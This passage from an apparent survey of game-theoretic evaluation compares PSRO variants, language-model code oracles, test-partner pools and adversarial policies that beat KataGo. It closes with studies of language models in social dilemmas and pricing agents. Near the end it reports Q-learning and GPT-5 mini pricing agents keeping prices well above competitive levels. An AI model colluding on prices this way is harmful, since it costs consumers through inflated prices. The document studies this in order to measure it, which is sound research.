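Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation-Free PSRO*, keep the separate training but skip the matches that fill the payoff table. Suppose four players have ten policies each, one of them new, and the evaluator wants 1,000 matches per combination. Filling in the missing entries then takes

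(10⁴ − 9⁴) × 1,000 ≈ 3.4 million matches

whereas training one response usually takes around 10,000. The new method keeps a rough table of results from the training matches instead. These results are partly out of date, because the new policy was still improving when it played them.

The method also limits the pool to 30 policies per player. When a new policy would exceed the limit, the program sorts the policies into groups using the rough table and the solve-and-remove procedure that Czarnecki and colleagues used to measure cycles. It then deletes the policy with the least weight in the last group.

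| Game | Time for standard PSRO, relative to the new method |
|---|---|
| Goofspiel (a bidding card game), two players | 1.81 times |
| Leduc poker | 2.58 times |
| Goofspiel, three players | 6.23 times |

In the two-player games, the faster method also reached lower exploitability than standard PSRO. But Liu and colleagues measured exploitability using equilibrium weights they computed for every method's pool, and they acknowledge that the final weights are hard to choose without an accurate table. An evaluator who wants Nash or α-Rank weights would therefore still have to simulate the missing pairings, though only once and only for the policies that remain.

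The deletion rule is a bigger concern for testing. In a pool of rock, paper, scissors and W, the rule would delete W first, even if the evaluator had added it by hand. Deletion helps training by giving the oracle more practice against each remaining opponent. That benefit doesn't apply to testing, so the evaluator can save every deleted policy and restore it before the test.

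## Tests with opponents from outside the pool

Researchers can't learn about partners that the loop never found by restoring deleted policies, so they test the loop's policies against opponents from elsewhere. These may be programs that other people wrote for other purposes, or agents that researchers train afterwards to beat the finished policies. In this section, except in the cooperative tests at the end, coverage means the share of an agent's exploitability that a pool's members can find.

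### Forty-three competition programs

The repeated rock-paper-scissors benchmark of Lanctot and colleagues supplies opponents that other people wrote. Its 43 programs come from two competitions that Darse Billings ran in the early 2000s. Contestants wrote 25 of them, and the other 18 are mostly simple "seed" programs, such as one that always plays rock and one that takes its moves from the digits of pi. Iocaine Powder, which won the first competition, keeps several predictions of its opponent's next move, works out counters to each, and plays whichever counter has done best so far. A match lasts 1,000 throws, so a player that detects that its opponent always plays rock can win almost 1,000 points.

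The benchmark combines a player's average and worst results into one number:

aggregate score = mean return over the 43 programs − largest mean loss to any one of them

Greenberg, the winner of the second competition, has the highest score, 288.2 − 3.7 = 284.5. A player that moves uniformly at random should score 0, but its measured score is −9.3 because the second term picks out the largest of 43 noisy averages. Differences of a few points in the worst loss therefore mean little. (The 2023 tables give one Q-learning agent a score of 8.10, which is a misprint. Its mean return of −0.52 minus its worst loss of 8.62 is −9.14, about the same as random play.)

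Lanctot and colleagues trained dedicated opponents against each program in the pool, using two algorithms, Q-learning and IMPALA, each with a memory of the last 1, 3, 5 or 10 rounds. They recorded the best result of the eight runs. These opponents won 420 points per match, compared with 316 for the most damaging program in the pool. The pool figure was therefore 75 per cent of the dedicated opponents' figure, and between 50 and 100 per cent for most individual programs. A better learner might have won more, so 75 per cent is an upper estimate of the pool's coverage. The researchers considered the agreement close enough to use the pool figure, which requires less computation, from then on. That may be reasonable for ranking players, but a single player could lose twice as much to a dedicated opponent as to the most damaging program in the pool.

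The benchmark also shows how much an agent gains from practising with its test opponents. An IMPALA agent that trained against all 43 programs averaged 220 points per match against them. When the researchers trained agents against 33 programs and tested them against the other ten, using 50 different splits, the average fell to between 120 and 130. An evaluator who publishes a partner pool should expect scores to rise simply because agents can train against it.

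### Responses written as programs

Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Space Response Oracles*, used the 43 programs to test a form of PSRO in which the oracle is a language model that writes code. Their method, CSRO, follows the usual loop with equilibrium weights and one shared pool for both players, but it produces each response in three steps:

1. Give the language model the rules, the required program format and information about the opponents in the equilibrium mixture. This can be their source code or a summary in plain language.
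2. Have the model write a Python program intended to beat the mixture.
3. Play the new program against the mixture and, in some versions, have the model revise it.

The researchers ran 20 rounds with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each round adds a program to the pool, even if that program doesn't beat the mixture.

The method has three versions, which differ in step 3. The single-attempt version keeps the first program the model writes. In linear refinement, if the program loses to the mixture, the model revises it up to ten times and stops once it breaks even. The most thorough version uses AlphaEvolve, a system that develops several groups of programs in parallel by having a language model rewrite the high-scoring ones.

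An earlier system, LLM-PSRO, also had a language model write the responses. Bachrach and colleagues demonstrated it in 2025. It generated several candidates and kept the best, without revising any of them, and it gave the model the opponents' full source code, which can outgrow the amount of text a model can read at once. Hennes and colleagues note that LLM-PSRO's programs faced only one another in its evaluation. CSRO's programs also faced the competition entries, with these results per match:

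| Player | Mean return | Largest loss to one program | Aggregate score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSRO with a neural network trained by IMPALA | −108.9 | 423.2 | −532.1 |
| CSRO, AlphaEvolve | 50.5 | 25.2 | 25.4 |
| CSRO, linear refinement, summaries | 99.3 | 31.6 | 67.7 |
| CSRO, linear refinement, source code | 159.8 | 37.7 | 122.1 |
| CSRO, single attempt, summaries | 130.2 | 66.7 | 63.5 |
| Language model (Gemma 3, 27B) predicting every move | 193.2 | 67.2 | 126.0 |

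Standard PSRO did far worse than random play, whereas all four CSRO versions won on average. The Gemma model's aggregate score was slightly higher than that of the best CSRO version, but it needs 1,000 model calls per match, while a CSRO program needs none once the model has written it.

Of the 14 CSRO versions that Hennes and colleagues tried, the four in the table had the lowest worst losses. The other ten had average worst losses between 83 and 614. Because this comparison used the same 43 programs, the four would probably do a little worse against new opponents.

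The version with a worst loss of 614 received no information about its opponents, but its mean return of 135.3 was higher than that of three of the four versions in the table. Giving the single-attempt version summaries of the opponents left its mean return about the same but cut its worst loss to about a ninth. So the model apparently knew enough about the game to beat typical programs without the loop, and information from the loop mainly protected it against the worst opponents.

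This prior knowledge also makes the competition programs a less independent test. Their code is public, and Hennes and colleagues acknowledge that the model's training data probably included strategies for the game. A language model may therefore have learned from the programs meant to serve as outside opponents. This is much less of a concern for a neural network that starts with no knowledge of the game. The best program from any run averaged 238.3, which would have placed it between second and third among the 43. It combines 32 predictors and relies most on those that have recently been right, a design that resembles Iocaine Powder's.

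### Why the version that lost least also won least

The AlphaEvolve version had the lowest worst loss of all 14 and also the lowest mean return. Hennes and colleagues attribute this to the mixture that the oracle trains against. Weak opponents lose their weight in that mixture as the pool improves, so a search for the highest payoff favours programs that do well against strong opponents. Code that detects an opponent who always plays rock would gain almost 1,000 points in a match against the corresponding competition program, but it gains nothing against a mixture of strong programs, so a thorough search does not select for it. Linear refinement stops as soon as a program breaks even, which may leave more of this code in place.

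The difference in mean return is better supported than the difference in worst loss. AlphaEvolve's mean return was 50.5 ± 1.9, compared with 159.8 ± 7.7 for linear refinement with source code, and this gap is much larger than the margins. AlphaEvolve's worst loss has a reported margin of 20.3 points, so it may not differ from the worst losses of 31.6 and 37.7 for linear refinement.

Results from poker show the trade-off isn't inevitable. Hennes and colleagues also tested players in 100-hand matches of Leduc poker against three opponents. The first opponent played a near-equilibrium strategy computed by CFR+, a form of counterfactual regret minimisation. The second always called, and the third folded whenever it could. Each row of the table is a player, and the middle columns show its average winnings per match.

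| Player | Against CFR+ | Against Always Call | Against Always Fold | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSRO, AlphaEvolve | −4.4 | 110.3 | 42.0 | 49.3 |
| CSRO, linear refinement | −9.8 | 83.8 | 57.3 | 43.8 |
| CSRO, single attempt | −19.6 | 99.7 | 41.0 | 40.4 |
| PSRO with a neural network | −58.4 | 57.7 | 40.7 | 13.3 |
| CFR+ | 0.0 | 62.1 | 57.4 | 39.8 |

Here AlphaEvolve has the smallest worst loss and the highest mean among the PSRO methods. If Always Call were left out, linear refinement would have the highest mean of the three CSRO versions, because it won about 15 points more than AlphaEvolve against Always Fold and lost only about 5 points more to CFR+. With only three opponents, replacing one could change the order.

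An evaluator can also read the programs, which is an advantage for testing that none of these scores measure. The best poker program estimates how often its opponent folds and calculates the expected value of each action, so it bluffs constantly against a player who always folds and stops bluffing against one who always calls. An evaluator could use the code to describe each partner in the pool and notice when two work the same way.

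### What the scores reveal about the pool

Both sets of results measure how well the final mixture plays. An evaluator who wants test partners needs to know what the pool contains, and the scores give only indirect evidence of that.

A loss to an outside program shows that the pool is missing something. If the payoff table is exact, the final mixture earns at least 0 on average against every member of its own pool, so a program that beats the mixture can't be a member or a copy of one. The neural PSRO pool must therefore contain nothing equivalent to the program that beat its mixture by 423 points. A win doesn't show whether the pool contains a program like the opponent, because a mixture may beat the program that always plays rock even if its pool contains nothing similar.

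A poor score could also come from the policies themselves. A neural network may play badly after a sequence of moves that did not occur in training, and a different learning algorithm might have done better with the same partners. The held-out tests by Lanctot and colleagues suggest that the choice of partners matters too. Their agents also used IMPALA and a recurrent network, but trained with 33 hand-written programs and won 120 to 130 points per match from unfamiliar ones. Hennes and colleagues' PSRO agents, which trained with partners from their own loop, lost 108.9. The comparison probably overstates the effect of the partners, because the two experiments had different settings and the hand-written training and test programs came from the same competitions.

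### Opponents trained to beat one agent

Training an opponent against a finished agent measures more directly what earlier tests missed. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) keep the agent's policy fixed and train an opponent that searches ahead, using that policy to predict the agent's replies. The amount the opponent wins is a lower bound on the agent's exploitability. In Leduc poker, where the exact exploitability is known, the method found between 86 and almost 100 per cent of it.

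In the same game, a near-equilibrium player won 0.72 per hand from a reinforcement learning agent that was slightly more exploitable than random play, only about 30 per cent of what a best response would have won. So a strong partner can beat an agent consistently and still reveal less than a third of its weakness.

Trained opponents also miss some weaknesses. In two-player Texas hold'em, the new method found 99 per cent of the exploitability of a player who acts at random, but only 69 per cent for one who always calls. An older method designed for poker found 65 per cent for the random player and 99 per cent for the one who always calls. An evaluator who used both methods would have found almost all of the exploitability of each player.

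In chess, the method beat an agent from an early stage of training but not agents from later stages. Timbers and colleagues think this was because the opponent it trained never won a game against the later agents and so had nothing to learn from. The chess agent did have weaknesses, since it couldn't beat the stronger settings of the chess program Stockfish.

In Go, the agent was a version of AlphaZero, which learns by playing against itself, and it had won every test game against two older Go programs. The trained opponent learned to beat AlphaZero through the scoring rules, however much AlphaZero searched. Human players remove clearly lost stones before counting the score, which would have given AlphaZero the win, but most computer versions of Go leave them on the board. A tester would have to decide whether losing this way counts as a weakness in the setting where the agent will play.

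In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Their first adversary exploited the scoring rules by getting KataGo to end the game too early. The researchers blocked this trick and trained another adversary, which gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning usually stays above 99 per cent until shortly before the capture.

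KataGo's search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. At 4,096 visits, it plays much better than any human.

| KataGo's search per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 72% |

Training the adversary took about 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. The adversary plays Go badly enough that amateurs beat it. People had used KataGo as a playing partner and analysis tool since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of no earlier case in which anyone exploited this weakness, so several years of varied opponents had apparently missed it. One of the researchers, an expert player, later learned the strategy from the adversary's games and won more than 90 per cent of his games against a KataGo program online.

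Equilibrium weights may keep a weak partner like this one. Suppose a pool contains KataGo, an amateur and the adversary. KataGo beats the amateur, the amateur beats the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo, so each gets about a third of the weight, as in rock-paper-scissors. The losing move W got no weight because it beats nothing. But if the adversary is missing from the pool, all the weight goes to KataGo and the test can't reveal the flaw.

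The result also counts against a simple reading of the spinning-top model. In the model's layered version, cycles occur only within a layer, so KataGo would have to share a layer with amateurs and can't be in a narrow layer at the top. A pool may stay small if it only needs to produce stronger ordinary play, but exposing every serious weakness requires strategies that few people would call strong.

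### Passing a fixed pool after training on it

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of the program's training games from positions typical of the attack. The original adversary then stopped winning. Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the improved program, and the adversary then won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. One alternated nine times between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional neural network with a vision transformer to see whether the convolutional design had caused the flaw.

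| Defence | Games lost to known attacks | Games lost to a new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on positions from known attacks | None to the original adversary | 91% at 512 visits (December 2023 version), 56% at 65,536 visits (May 2024 version) |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A few per cent | 81% at 512 visits, 42% at 65,536 visits |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% to the original adversary at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits |

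The nine-round defence closely resembles an agent that passes a test against a fixed partner pool. With enough search, the final program beat all nine of the adversaries it had trained against, so an evaluator who tested it only against those nine would have called it robust. Yet a new adversary, trained with less than 5 per cent of the compute used to train the program, won 81 per cent of games against it at 512 visits. The defence still had some value, since the same adversary won only 4 per cent at 4,096 visits. The 42 per cent at 65,536 visits came from a different opponent, the last adversary in the series, which the final program had never trained against.

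All the adversaries in the nine rounds captured a ring of stones but differed in details such as the ring's size and the stones inside it. A person who understands the trick can defend against each variation about equally easily, but the program had to learn them separately. Partners that seem redundant to an evaluator may therefore bring out different failures in an agent, which is a reason to check results before removing near-duplicates from a pool.

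Tseng and colleagues suggest that PSRO might discover such attacks automatically and train them away, but they did not test it. If each response took 14 per cent of KataGo's training compute, as the ring-capturing adversary did, 20 rounds would take almost three times as much compute as training KataGo. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (2022) provides some evidence for the general idea using another method. It reports that agents trained against a population of opponents resisted new adversaries better than agents trained by self-play, though some self-play agents were already robust and the necessary population size varied with the environment.

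### Comparing pools as test sets

The closest thing to a direct comparison of test pools comes from cooperative games. *ZSC-Eval* trains each candidate partner with the normal task reward plus extra reward for particular events in the game. It selects the partners whose best responses differ most, then adds snapshots from earlier in their training, when they scored about half as well, so that the pool also includes less skilled partners.

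To check the pool, the researchers ranked five training methods by how well their agents worked with human players in two Overcooked kitchens. They then ranked the methods again using three kinds of artificial partner. The table shows the rank correlation between each of these rankings and the human one, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

| Test partners | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
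|---|---|---|
| *ZSC-Eval* pool | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Agents trained to imitate humans | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Self-play agents | 0.70 | 0.10 |

In Counter Circuit, COLE ranked first with the self-play partners but fourth with humans. Five methods and two kitchens are a small sample, and swapping two adjacent methods in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.9. But the drop to 0.10 is large enough to suggest that the source of the partners can change which method appears best.

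Drawing different partners from the same source seems to matter less. *CooT* (2025), a study of agents that adapt to new partners, repeated its evaluation with two more randomly drawn sets of partners, and the relative performance of the leading methods stayed stable. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) still uses the *ZSC-Eval* procedure to select 12 test partners for each layout, from 24 candidates in one game and 60 in another.

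None of these pools comes from PSRO. Studies that compare PSRO pools usually play them against each other. Muller and colleagues trained two pools for simulated three-a-side football, one with α-Rank weights and one with equal weights, then matched the eight best agents from each. The α-Rank pool won clearly. *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* (2021), an earlier version of the study that used the plane with peaks, ranks players from several PSRO variants with Elo ratings. These contests show which pool contains stronger players, but not which pool would reveal more about a third agent.

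No published study appears to use a PSRO pool as held-out test partners and compare it with other pools. The rock-paper-scissors benchmark could be used for such a study by having each of the 43 competition programs play every program in a CSRO pool. The average of the 43 programs' worst losses could then be compared with the 420 points that the trained learners found, and with the result for random samples of the competition programs as large as the pool. Repeating the calculation with only the CSRO programs that have equilibrium weight would show how much coverage the pool loses when the others are dropped.

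## Empirical games of language models and pricing agents

The rock-paper-scissors pools grew through a search for new opponents. Evaluators of language models usually skip this search and use existing models. They treat each model, with its prompt and settings, as one choice in an empirical game and fill in the payoff table by having the models play one another.

This procedure does not search for missing strategies. The pool contains only the models the researchers included, so an equilibrium of the table rules out only gains from switching to another model in the pool. Coverage again means the number of distinct behaviours that the weighted partners bring out of an agent, such as exploiting a cooperator, retaliating against a defector or returning to cooperation after a lapse.

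### Six models in four dilemmas

*CoopEval* builds such games from six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, with and without reasoning. The rankings are dated because newer models have come out, but they still show how different weights affect a score.

The models play four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used above. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differ, the seller with the lower price earns that price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the returns. In the public goods game, three players each keep 1 point or contribute it to a pot, which grows by half and is then split equally. In a single round of any of these games, players who reason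 about their own payoffs defect.

The researchers then add mechanisms that can make cooperation worthwhile. With repetition, the same players have an 80 per cent chance of meeting again after each round and see the last three rounds. With reputation, partners change every round but can see one another's records. With mediation, players can let a mediator act for them according to a published plan. With contracts, they agree on payments that depend on what each player does. The models propose the mediators and contracts and vote on them.

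Every combination of models played three times, making more than 50,000 decisions in total. Reputation was the exception because partners changed constantly, leaving no fixed pairings to enter in a payoff table, so the researchers could report only average payoffs.

They scored each model in the other settings in three ways. The first score is the model's mean payoff with all combinations weighted equally. The second is its payoff against the final population produced by replicator dynamics. All six models start with equal shares of the population. At each of 1,000 steps, the program multiplies each model's share by e^(0.1 × payoff), where the payoff is what the model earns against the current population, and rescales the shares to add up to 1. The third score is the model's rank by deviation rating.

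The next table gives the average payoff across the population, on a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Equal weights | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Reputation reached only 0.321, and 0.227 when players could also see the records of their partners' earlier partners.

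Both columns use the same matches with different weights, so the rise from 0.587 to 0.992 doesn't mean that any model learned to cooperate. The researchers prove that each mechanism can support full cooperation in equilibrium, but universal defection is also an equilibrium, so theory didn't guarantee the result.

### Which partners selection removes

Without a mechanism, selection removes the partner that others can exploit. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o cooperated about half the time and the other models almost always defected. A constant defector earns 1 from each of the five defectors, counting its own copy, and 2 on average from GPT-4o, so its mean is (5 × 1 + 2)/6 = 1.17, which is what GPT-5.2 and Gemini without reasoning each scored. After selection, both scored 1.00 because GPT-4o had lost its share of the population.

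Suppose a new agent defects against defectors but cooperates with GPT-4o. With equal weights, it would average 1.00, so its score would differ from that of a model that exploits GPT-4o. After selection, both would score 1.00, and the evaluator couldn't tell which one exploits a cooperative partner.

With a mechanism in place, selection removes the erratic partners instead. GPT-4o sometimes recognised in its reasoning that one action was always best but still chose at random to "stay unpredictable". It lost points by doing this, but a partner that occasionally lapses is useful in a test because it shows whether an agent can recover from someone else's mistake. Many of these models apparently recover badly. In the reputation games, they defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against a partner that had defected in the previous round, which testers would never see if every partner always cooperated.

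The public goods game with contracts shows how much the three scores can differ. Each player earns 1 if all three defect and 1.5 if all three contribute, but free-riding and contract payments can move a player's payoff below 1 or above 1.5.

| Model | Mean payoff, equal weights | Payoff after selection | Average deviation rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.15 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 1.61 | 1.46 | 4.5 |
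| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 1.64 | 1.50 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4o | 1.26 | 1.36 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 1.78 | 1.47 | 3.5 |

Claude has the lowest mean, less than it would earn if everyone defected, yet it shares the best deviation rank. The researchers say that Claude is sometimes too nice under contracts, and that the problem usually fades as GPT-4o and Qwen, which occasionally defect, become rarer. The margin on Claude's mean is wide (0.62), so one of the three runs probably accounts for most of the loss. A tester would still want to know about that run, and it is easiest to see with equal weights.

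Qwen, by contrast, falls in the ranking. In one run that the researchers plot, it drops from second best at the start to second worst after selection. Averaged over three runs, it drops from first to third, so the plotted run shows a larger drop than usual.

Selection also magnifies small differences in payoff. If one model's payoff stays 0.1 below another's for 1,000 steps, the ratio of its share to the other's falls by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the six means lie between 1.70 and 1.82, with margins of up to 0.07, so noise may determine which models disappear. The researchers acknowledge that three runs may be too few to draw conclusions about single combinations, so they rely on aggregates.

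Selection weights are a reasonable way to estimate which partners an agent would meet if users kept switching to whatever model earned the most, and researchers still use them for this. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) starts with equal shares of three types of agent built on the model Kimi-K2, and finds that simple payoff maximisers take over in one of its games. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) applies replicator dynamics to the repeated prisoner's dilemma and tests how well populations withstand swarms of adversarial agents. This design deliberately adds hostile partners, which a test of dispositions needs if selection would otherwise remove them.

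### Prompts as a third player

A language model's score depends on the questions as well as the opponents. Liu and colleagues ranked 17 models using a game in which the questions are also strategies, and the ranking held steady when they added hundreds of copied prompts. One player picks a prompt, and two others, the "king" and the "rebel", each pick a model to answer it. A judge's preference between the answers determines the king's payoff, which ranges from −1 to 1. The rebel gets the negative of that payoff, or −1 if it picks the same model as the king. The prompt player gets the absolute value of the king's payoff, so it does best with prompts that separate the two models.

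Liu and colleagues used a simulation to show what can go wrong with Elo ratings, which reflect average results. In their simulation, a model is a list of skill levels and a prompt is a set of weights on those skills. Suppose two of three prompts test mathematics and one tests writing. An extra point of skill in mathematics then raises a model's average margin by 2/3, and an extra point in writing by 1/3. A developer who wants a higher rating will therefore work on mathematics.

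The researchers repeatedly added a new model that topped the current ratings. Over 32 trials with Elo, the models' skills became concentrated in whatever the initial prompts tested most. Adding prompts that, on average, separated the existing models well made the concentration worse. Equilibrium ratings kept the range of skills broad because they shifted weight to prompts on other skills as the leading models changed. The simulated developers care only about ratings, so the simulation shows an incentive, not how real companies behave. The same incentive would apply to an agent trained for a high average against a published partner pool, where the most common type of partner would matter most.

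To choose among equilibria without rewarding copies, Liu and colleagues replace ordinary entropy with a measure they call affinity entropy. In the version they used, it is

H = 1 − Σ_i (Σ_j K_ij × x_j / n_j)²

where x_j is the weight on strategy j and K_ij is the similarity of strategies i and j, from 0 to 1, with 1 for copies. The divisor n_j is the square root of the sum of the squared entries in column j of K.

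Take a strategy A and two copies of a strategy B, with no similarity between A and B. The divisor is 1 for A and √2 for each copy. If A has weight a and the copies have total weight b, the formula gives

H = 1 − a² − 2 × (b/√2)² = 1 − a² − b²

This is the value for A and a single B, no matter how the copies split b. H is therefore highest when A has half the weight and the two copies share the other half. Ordinary entropy is highest when each entry has a third of the weight, which gives B two thirds. The researchers use the mixture with the highest affinity entropy as the reference point when they select an equilibrium.

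They calculate similarity from payoffs:

K_ij = e^(−D/(2σ)²)

D is the average squared difference between the two strategies' payoffs across the other players' choices, and σ sets how quickly similarity falls as D grows. Like the payoff-row measures of difference, this measure treats Always Cooperate and Tit for Tat as copies if the pool contains nothing else. Adding Always Defect, against which Always Cooperate earns 0 per round and Tit for Tat earns 0.9, raises D to 0.81/3 = 0.27. With σ = 0.5, their similarity is 0.76. The measure can preserve a distinctive partner's weight only if the pool already contains a strategy against which that partner's payoff differs from the others'.

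On the original prompts, the equilibrium rankings differed little from Elo, with a few models moving by one or two places. A small subset of the prompts had most of the influence, as the two AgentBench tasks did under Nash averaging. Gemini 1.5 Pro stayed in first place but was also the judge, and Liu and colleagues warn that a judge may favour its own answers.

### Ten training runs for every algorithm

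Trained agents also vary with the random seed, as the laser-tag experiment showed. Li and Wellman deal with this by making each training algorithm a strategy in the empirical game. They compared 17 methods, including PSRO and three simple hand-written rules, on a negotiation task in which two players take turns proposing how to divide a set of goods. The whole set is worth 10 points to each player, but they value the individual items differently. If they reach no deal, both get nothing.

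The procedure has four steps:

1. Obtain ten policies from each method, one per seed, and estimate the payoff of every pairing of policies from 20,000 simulated negotiations.
2. For each method, draw ten of its policies with replacement, and let an even mixture of them represent the method.
3. Build the 17-by-17 payoff table, find its highest-entropy equilibrium and compute each method's regret when the opponent plays that equilibrium.
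4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a million times, and report the spread of the results.

Each draw omits any given run with probability 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent, so a method's regret will vary widely between draws if its good result depends on one lucky run. The draws measure variation between seeds but not the effect of other training settings, which stayed fixed.

Li and Wellman compared methods in a game of up to ten rounds and in a longer one where delay reduced payoffs. The same four methods had the lowest regret in both games, and three of them searched ahead before each move. Ranking the methods by equally weighted average payoff gave a somewhat different order. In the shorter game, a method that added search to independent learners came third by average payoff but eighth by regret. Li and Wellman conclude that regret is better for identifying robust methods.

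PSRO's final mixture came seventh in one game and tenth in the other. Its last best response, used alone, came sixth and thirteenth, and its regret in the second game had the widest margin of error of any method in either game. An evaluator who uses a single response from a PSRO run as a test partner should therefore expect a noticeably different one from another run.

Regret-based scoring can give little weight to useful test partners, including two of the hand-written rules. The "Tough" negotiator never accepts an offer and always demands as much as possible for itself, so it would show whether an agent gives in to an aggressive partner. The "Soft" negotiator accepts everything, so it would show whether an agent takes everything from a partner who lets it. But a strategy needs zero regret to have weight in an equilibrium, and the average regrets in the two games were 1.8 and 4.5 for Tough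 and 3.2 and 1.9 for Soft. The two rules therefore had almost no influence on any other method's score.

### Pricing agents that may collude

In a market, cooperation between agents can be the harm an evaluator is looking for. In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) adapt the same kind of framework to ask whether pricing programs would keep prices high if their owners chose them rationally. Two firms repeatedly set prices for similar products. The collusion index is 0 per cent when average profit equals the competitive level and 100 per cent when it equals monopoly profit.

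The researchers trained 500 pairs of agents with Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the long-term profit from each price in each situation. They sorted the policies by how much they earned with their training partners and against a best-responding opponent. "Colluding" policies did well with their partners but could be exploited, "robust colluding" policies did well in both cases, and "less colluding" policies earned little with their partners. They combined each group with fast, medium or slow learning during the test and added a fast learner with a random start, making ten strategies. They excluded pairings of agents that had trained together, because such pairs could exceed 80 per cent collusion with little or no adaptation.

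Matches lasted 10,000 rounds, or about three months if prices change every 15 minutes. When the firms had equal costs, Luo and colleagues found one equilibrium in which both use fast-learning colluding agents and the index is about 70 per cent. In the highest-entropy equilibrium, where the robust agents hold about half the weight, the index is about 50 per cent. The measured level of collusion therefore depends on which equilibrium the evaluator reports.

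With unequal costs, the cheaper firm uses less colluding agents and the other uses mostly robust ones. An earlier experiment by other researchers had found an index of 75.9 per cent with an even larger cost gap, but there both firms ran identically configured algorithms. Luo and colleagues conclude that collusion no longer persists when firms choose their strategies rationally. Their rounded payoffs suggest a milder conclusion. Over all 10,000 rounds, these imply an index of about 25 per cent with unequal costs, compared with 35 per cent for the highest-entropy equilibrium with equal costs and 50 per cent for the equilibrium of fast colluding agents. (These figures are lower than the 50 and 70 per cent above, presumably because they include the early rounds, when the agents were still adapting.)

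The study also shows how strongly the weights depend on which agents are in the pool. The researchers repeated the equal-cost analysis with colluding and robust agents at five closely spaced learning rates. They trained a separate set of agents with the upper confidence bound (UCB) method, which picks the price with the highest optimistic profit estimate, and added one Q-learning agent to that pool.

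| Pool | Highest-entropy equilibrium weights |
|---|---|
| Ten Q-learning strategies | Colluding 0.49, robust 0.51 across three learning rates |
| Colluding and robust Q-learning at five learning rates | Robust 1.00 across two learning rates |
| 13 UCB strategies | Colluding (rate 0.5) 0.50, robust (rate 0.5) 0.50 |
| The same 13 and one Q-learning agent with a random start | Q-learning agent 0.48, robust UCB (rate 1) 0.50, colluding UCB (rate 0.5) 0.01 |

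In the second pool, the colluding agents lose all their weight, although switching to the one with rate 0.5 would lower a player's profit by only about 0.003 per round, or 3 per cent of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit. In the last pool, one newcomer has nearly half the weight. It had none among the Q-learning strategies, where most of the others could exploit it. An evaluator with only the UCB agents would have had no reason to suspect that such a partner mattered.

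Luo and colleagues also tested language models as pricing agents, using GPT-5 mini with different instructions and different records of earlier play. They left out the smaller GPT-5 nano because it mostly went straight to the competitive price whoever it faced. To limit costs, they allowed only four prices and 50 rounds. Two of the six agents form equilibria when both firms use them. One has a record of play with Tit for Tat and an instruction to predict its rival's strategy and respond to it. The other has a record of play with a robust Q-learning policy and no strategic instruction. When either agent plays a copy of itself or the other agent, profits are 58 to 75 per cent of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. An agent with no record of earlier play usually set the competitive price.

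The two agents differ in how they respond to a price cut. The agent trained on Tit for Tat can bring prices back up after a long competitive spell by repeatedly setting a high price. The other quickly returns to competitive pricing and tends to stay there. Both have zero regret, so the equilibrium score doesn't distinguish them. When all partners are weighted equally, their scores on the collusion scale are 37 and 26 per cent. The whole gap comes from partners with no equilibrium weight, mainly an agent given a record of self-play and instructed to predict and respond. Against that partner, the agent trained on Tit for Tat earned 0.26 per round, while the other earned 0.21, slightly less than the competitive profit of 0.22.
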